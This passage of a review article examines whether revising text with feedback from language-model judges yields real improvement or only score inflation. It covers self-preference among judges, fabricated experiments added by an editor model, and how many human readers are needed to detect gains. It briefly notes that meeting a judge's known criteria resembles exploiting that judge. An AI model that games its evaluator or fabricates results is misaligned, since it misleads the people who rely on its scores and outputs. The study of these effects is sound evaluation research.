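| Version | Human score, self-feedback | Human score, InstructScore's feedback | InstructScore's own score |
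|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 | −10 |
| First revision | −12 | −2 | −6 |
| Second revision | −11 | −1 | −1 |

InstructScore identified the place, type and severity of each error but did not supply the right wording. GPT-4 corrected the errors once it knew where they were, so the obstacle in this example was finding them.

The improvement that BLEURT measured across all the Yoruba sentences is weaker evidence than it seems, because BLEURT used the same reference translations as InstructScore. Xu and colleagues also didn't test GPT-4 as a judge with access to the reference, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the benefit came from InstructScore's weights rather than from the reference.

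Liu and colleagues' experiment with parliamentary translations comes closer to changing only which model is the judge, because none of the judges saw a reference translation. Feedback from other models still made the translations worse, though slightly less so than the writer's own feedback.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes the opposite test, which kept the same weights and changed the procedure. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers even when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. The candidate answer was visible in both cases. Qwen3-4B could solve most of these problems, but seeing the candidate answer seems to have influenced its solution unless it wrote down its own answer first.

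This is a very large effect for a change that required no new model, but it depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In a programming test, committing to its own solution first made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. A stronger judge can help in such cases because it has knowledge that the writer lacks. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) cites a similar result from earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, in which models gained only modestly from repairing their own code and the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's draft.

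The information a judge has therefore seems to matter more than whether it shares the writer's weights, at least for tasks with a right answer. A judge with different weights helps mainly when it has information the writer lacks. An essay has no reference version, so it is much less clear what information would help a judge score one. Before reading the draft, the judge could list what a strong essay on the subject would need, but the list might include the same vague reflections that inflated the scores.

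### The missing experiment

No experiment has paired every writer model with every judge model over several rounds and had people rate the revised texts. Alexander came closest, with seven models from five developers. In each run, a writer found a dataset, analysed it and wrote a short paper. A judge marked the project against a 26-item rubric, and the writer revised it twice. Each of the 49 pairs of writer and judge completed three runs. All seven judges also marked the first and last versions from every run.

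Scores rose with every grader, from 59% to 76% on average. The smallest average rise was 13 percentage points, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader. Models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher on average than the other graders did. Each model was both writer and grader, so differences in strictness should largely cancel out of that average.

The models had also written the first versions and may have overrated those just as much, so the 9 points don't measure inflation. Some of the difference could also come from graders rewarding writers who followed their advice. Checking how a model marked its own projects when another model had supplied the feedback would separate this effect from self-preference. The stated author would have been an unreliable basis for favouritism here, since 44% of the final projects named the wrong developer for the model that wrote them.

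Some evidence points to real improvement. The share of projects whose code ran and whose paper rendered rose from 73% to 79% when the writers revised with feedback and to 80% when they revised without it, so the grader's comments don't seem to have helped with this part of the task. For six of the seven writers, the other graders gave projects revised with feedback an average of 78%, compared with 74% for those revised without it. Human teaching assistants marked students' projects for comparison but not the models' projects, so nobody knows how much of the remaining rise people would have recognised.

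A complete experiment would start with texts by people and use at least two models from each developer. For a text revised by writer i with feedback from judge j, let I(i, j, k) be the inflation in the scores of a third model, k, reading each version alone. It could then be divided up as follows:

I(i, j, k) = shared + own·[k = i] + family·[k related to i] + guidance·[k = j] + error

Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a model doesn't count as related to itself. The guidance term measures how far the text has adapted to the judge that supplied the feedback. When the same model writes and judges, the own and guidance terms always appear together, so you need runs with a separate judge to tell them apart.

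The number of ratings would be manageable. Eight models and the 23 essays from Pan and colleagues' experiment would give 64 pairs of writer and judge and 1,472 final essays. With three readers for each essay, that makes 4,416 ratings, compared with about 2,760 in the original study. Adding models would also help more than adding essays. For a comparison like the one with product descriptions, Żatuchin estimates that eight models with 200 trials per pair would detect a 5-point own-model premium about as reliably as five models with 3,000.

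The model scores alone could reveal the own, family and guidance terms, because these raise some judges' scores more than others'. Detecting the shared term requires human readers, because if every judge overrates the revised text by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would after a real improvement.

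## Do human readers find the revised text better?

Few studies of revision have asked human readers whether the text improved, and some of those asked too few people to distinguish a small gain from none.

### When a rating counts as flat

A rating can be modelled as the text's quality plus an error that depends on the reader. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two readers' ratings equals the share of the variation that comes from the texts. Hatzel and colleagues analysed peer reviews in which this correlation was 0.264. Under this model, differences between papers would explain about a quarter of the variation in ratings, and differences between reviewers would explain the rest.

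Averaging several ratings reduces the error. With k readers and a correlation of r, the share that comes from the texts rises to

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For r = 0.264, this is 52% with three readers and 78% with ten.

The correlation also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. It was 0.408 for rejected papers and 0.210 for accepted ones, although only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review. Accepted papers are probably closer in quality, so reviewer error makes up more of the variation in their scores. Successive versions of one text are likely to be even closer in quality.

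Suppose ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.264 between ratings of the same text. With 23 texts and three ratings per version, as in each setting of the essay experiment, the 95% margin of error on the average change is about ±0.57 points, even if revision changes every text by the same amount. Such a study would miss a true half-point change about six times in ten. Average ratings can therefore be called flat only if the margin of error rules out any change large enough to matter.

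### Ten rounds on 984 papers

Hatzel and colleagues found that model judges are inconsistent too. They used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for major language-processing conferences. About two thirds of the papers had been accepted. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, scoring it from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, then edited it in response to the review and repeated the process for ten rounds.

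The researchers tried three editing prompts. One allowed only cosmetic changes, the default neither forbade nor encouraged deeper ones, and the third permitted fabricated experiments and results. As a baseline, Qwen also scored the unedited papers repeatedly. The table compares the first and last scores. An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Editing | Score fell | Same | Score rose | Effect size |
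|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% | −0.03 |
| Cosmetic only | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% | 0.20 |
| Default | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication allowed | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% | 0.10 |

Scores rose for 36% of the papers after cosmetic editing, but they also rose for 27% in the baseline, where nothing had changed, so the editing can't explain all of the rises. Subtracting the falls from the rises gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, a net 13.6% of papers rose with cosmetic editing, while a net 1.0% fell without editing. In a separate test with the same review prompt, 79.1% of the time three Qwen reviews of an unchanged paper did not all give the same score.

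When the editor was allowed to fabricate, about as many scores rose as with cosmetic editing, but more fell. The editor mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing stronger evidence.

The experiment can't show whether the papers improved, because no person reviewed the edited versions. The original human reviews provide H(0), but H(10) is missing, so all, some or none of the rise in the model's score could be inflation. Cosmetic edits don't improve a paper's findings, but the editor also reorganised material, which could have made some papers clearer. Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for a study in which people review both versions.

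### Complaints that disappeared

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to six rounds of submission and review of papers written by people and by models. In the 2026 version, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored the papers from 1 to 10. One revision raised the average score of the human-written papers by 0.26 to 0.30 points, depending on the reviewer.

That comparison has no unedited baseline. A baseline matters even more here than in the previous experiment because the researchers revised only papers that had scored below 6. Some of those papers had probably received low scores by chance and would tend to score higher the next time without any editing.

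Scores did not rise for every kind of paper. Most of the human-written papers that still scored low after the sixth round were about models' failures or risks. GPT-5.5's average score for these papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five revisions, although conference reviewers had accepted several of them. The researchers selected this group for its low final scores, which partly explains why it did not improve.

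People also checked 22 pairs of original and revised papers, but they judged whether the revision had dealt with specific complaints, not whether the paper was better. The complaints had appeared in the model's first review but not in its second. The revisions had addressed 81 of the 174 complaints that rewriting could have fixed, which Li and colleagues consider consistent with the higher scores. But the other 93 had disappeared without being fixed, so a shorter list of faults in a new review is poor evidence of a better paper.

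The study asked people whether they preferred model-written or human-written papers on the same subjects overall. In 15 pairs where the model reviewer had most favoured the model's paper, people chose the human's paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the model's in 10, with three ties. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that people disagreed with the reviewer.

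### Papers that readers preferred

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, asked people more directly whether the revised text was better. Their system first searched for a rubric on which a model's scores predicted a paper's future citations. It then revised papers for up to 120 steps to raise their scores on that rubric, building on the highest-scoring version so far. The prompt allowed changes only to the presentation, and the software blocked edits to tables.

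The model's scores rose, most of all for borderline and rejected papers. Researchers and engineers with relevant doctorates, or working toward one, then compared 364 originals with their revisions without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair:

| Readers who preferred the revision | Papers |
|---|---|
| All three | 174 |
| Two | 113 |
| One | 65 |
| None | 12 |

A majority of readers preferred the revision for 287 papers (79%), and 74.5% of all individual votes went to the revision. This is good evidence that a loop guided entirely by a model's scores can produce text that people prefer.

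The readers hardly agreed about which papers had improved, though. Two readers of the same pair made the same choice 67% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if each had just favoured revisions at the overall rate. That is a κ of about 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The overall preference was clear only because the study had so many papers.

A preference also doesn't measure how much better the revision is. The model's rubric score and the readers' votes are on different scales, so comparing them can't show how much the score was inflated. The study didn't test whether readers would have preferred an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues warn that the rewriter may have introduced subtle inaccuracies despite its instructions.

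### Messages tested on imitation readers

*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) is about counter-narratives, short messages that answer misleading or hateful claims. A loop revised the instructions of agents that wrote replies to 20 pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. Eighteen other agents, imitating real pro-Russian users of X, scored the replies for persuasiveness, emotional engagement and likelihood of being shared.

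Two people then compared 360 pairs of messages from the loop. Their choices matched the agents' scores only for persuasiveness, and only when the scores were far apart. They also complained of bad grammar, incoherent metaphors and misused emojis. The agents had raised their scores for emotional engagement and sharing, but those gains had little to do with what these two readers liked.

The researchers added instructions about grammar, coherence and natural phrasing, then ran a new test with 480 pairs. In half of the pairs, one message came from a refined prompt and the other from an unrefined prompt. The same two people chose the message from the refined prompt 82% of the time for persuasiveness, 81% for emotional engagement and 84% for sharing.

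This result supports the whole procedure but not the model-scored loop alone, because human complaints had changed the prompts between the two tests. The unrefined prompts appear to have lacked the new writing instructions, and adding those instructions to them would have shown how much the loop contributed. The human judges were also the people whose complaints had led to the change.

An earlier pilot with five political-science students suggests why two judges are too few. Each student chose fairly consistently, but their rankings of the messages differed widely. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 to 1, averaged 0.33, while five random rankings would average 0.2. A W of 0.33 means the average correlation between two students was about 0.16. Each student saw different pairs, which lowers the figure, but their individual consistency suggests that they differed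 in taste and weren't just careless. Kronfeld and colleagues chose the two most consistent students for the later tests, but those two may not be typical readers.

### Answers revised from expert criticism

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) had 411 finance professionals compare how chatbots answered 520 questions about companies. A model then produced two revised versions of the answers, one using the professionals' written critiques and the other using only their votes for the best answer. For the second version, the model had to infer why that answer had won.

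For the final test, the researchers chose the 50 questions on which the professionals had agreed most about the best answer. Another 100 professionals rated that answer and its two revisions side by side, without knowing which was which. Each question received about ten sets of ratings.

| Version | Mean rating, 1 to 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 2.09 |
| Revised from critiques | 7.33 | 1.84 |
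| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 1.88 |

Both gains were statistically significant. However, the analysis treated the 500 sets of ratings as independent, even though they came from 100 people and covered only 50 questions. The true margin of error is therefore probably wider than the published tests imply.

Many ratings also fell after revision, which the average does not show. The original had the highest average rating for 18 of the 50 questions. The weakest originals gained up to four points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues attribute this loss to needless restructuring. The correlation between an original's rating and its gain was −0.90. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because an unluckily low rating for the original makes the gain look larger. If the ratings of originals and revisions were unrelated but equally spread, the correlation would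 still be −0.71.

Written critiques did only 0.04 points better than votes, and the difference was not significant. The study also did not test answers that a model revised without human input. A model told simply to improve the answers might therefore have achieved much of the gain without the experts.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models can find faults and whether they can fix them. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked the answers using a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions for each problem. The table gives the percentage of answers that satisfied every item, first without revision and then on the fifth attempt with different kinds of help.

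| Model | First answer | No help | Shown the checklist | Told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | Not reported | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | Not reported | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

These models, all from 2025 or earlier, gained almost nothing when they had to find the faults themselves. When they were given half of the failed items, they fixed those and made little progress on the rest. Law was a partial exception, since Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there without help.

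The feedback came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for marking, so the large gains show that models can satisfy criteria they know, which is also what a model does when it exploits a judge. Experts considered 96.1% of a sample of checklist items appropriate, so meeting them probably did improve many answers. But no person rated the revised answers, and a good checklist can still omit qualities that readers value.

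*Feedback Friction*, a 2025 study cited in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), found that models can keep a wrong answer even after targeted criticism from a source that knows the right one.

### Which revisions people liked

The results from people, including those described in earlier sections, vary with the kind of text and the source of the criticism:

| Text | Source of criticism | Human verdict | How people judged |
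|---|---|---|---|
| College essays, GPT-3.5 | Same model as writer | Worse in the last round | One version at a time |
| Translations from Yoruba | Same model as writer | Almost no change | Each version scored separately |
| Replies in conversation | Same model as writer | Revision preferred more often | Comparison |
| Machine-learning papers | Model with a rubric that predicts citations | Revision preferred for 79% | Comparison |
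| Counter-narratives | Imitation readers, then two people | Refined message chosen over 80% of the time | Comparison |
| Financial briefs | Finance professionals | Up 0.4 to 0.5 points | Side by side |

Human criticism does not seem to be essential, since people also preferred papers and replies that models had revised from models' criticism. The kind of fault may matter more than whether the critic is human, because a model can often reorganise a confusing paper but can't correct a translation error it doesn't recognise or supply an experience that a student never described. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cites a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved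 accuracy less consistently.

The effect of revision also depends on the quality of the starting text. Strong financial answers got worse, and cosmetic editing raised Qwen's scores more for rejected papers (an effect size of 0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13). Regression to the mean cannot explain the difference between the two groups of papers, because human decisions, not Qwen's scores, defined the groups, and neither group's scores rose without editing.

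The way people judged the texts could also explain the whole pattern. They saw the versions together in every favourable result, but judged each version separately in both unfavourable ones. Small differences are easier to notice in a comparison, so most readers could prefer a slightly improved version even if its rating would barely change. Ling and colleagues also warn that side-by-side reading may draw attention to visible structure and away from content. The two unfavourable results also come from older models, so the table can't separate the effects of task, method and model.

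Even when readers prefer the revision, that doesn't prove the criticism helped, because later attempts also benefit from extra computation and extra samples (*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, 2026).

### How many readers and texts are enough

The number of ratings needed to detect a half-point change depends on three sources of error:

SE² = σ_d²/n + 2σ_e²/(n·k) + σ_r²/R

SE is the standard error of the average change. There are n texts, k ratings of each version and R readers in all. σ_d measures how much the true change varies from text to text, σ_e is the error in a single rating, and σ_r measures how much readers differ in their preference for revised text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change at the usual 5% significance level, SE must be at most 0.5/2.8, or about 0.18.

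Suppose, as before, that ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.264, which makes σ_e about 1.7. Suppose also that σ_d and σ_r are both 1 point, and that each reader rates as many originals as revisions. The required numbers are then:

| Ratings of each version | Texts, if readers' tastes don't differ | Texts, with 100 readers whose tastes differ | Total ratings from the 100 readers |
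|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | 316 | 632 |
| 3 | 94 | 136 | 816 |
| 10 | 50 | 73 | 1,460 |

About 140 texts with three ratings per version would therefore be enough if 100 readers each gave roughly eight ratings. More texts can't make up for too few readers, because with fewer than 32, differences in taste alone would make the standard error too large. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) makes the same point about studies that account for individual annotators.

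These figures depend on the assumed values, and published simulations suggest that they are somewhat low. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10) takes at least ten ratings per text for 100 texts, even when readers are fairly consistent. The usual design of 100 texts and three raters would generally miss a difference that small.

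Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more texts or more ratings of each. In the formula, extra texts reduce two of the errors, while extra ratings per text reduce only one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports using more texts for translation, where rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which used seven datasets, found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can sometimes be the better use of the budget. A small pilot that measures how much readers and texts vary would be the safest way to choose.
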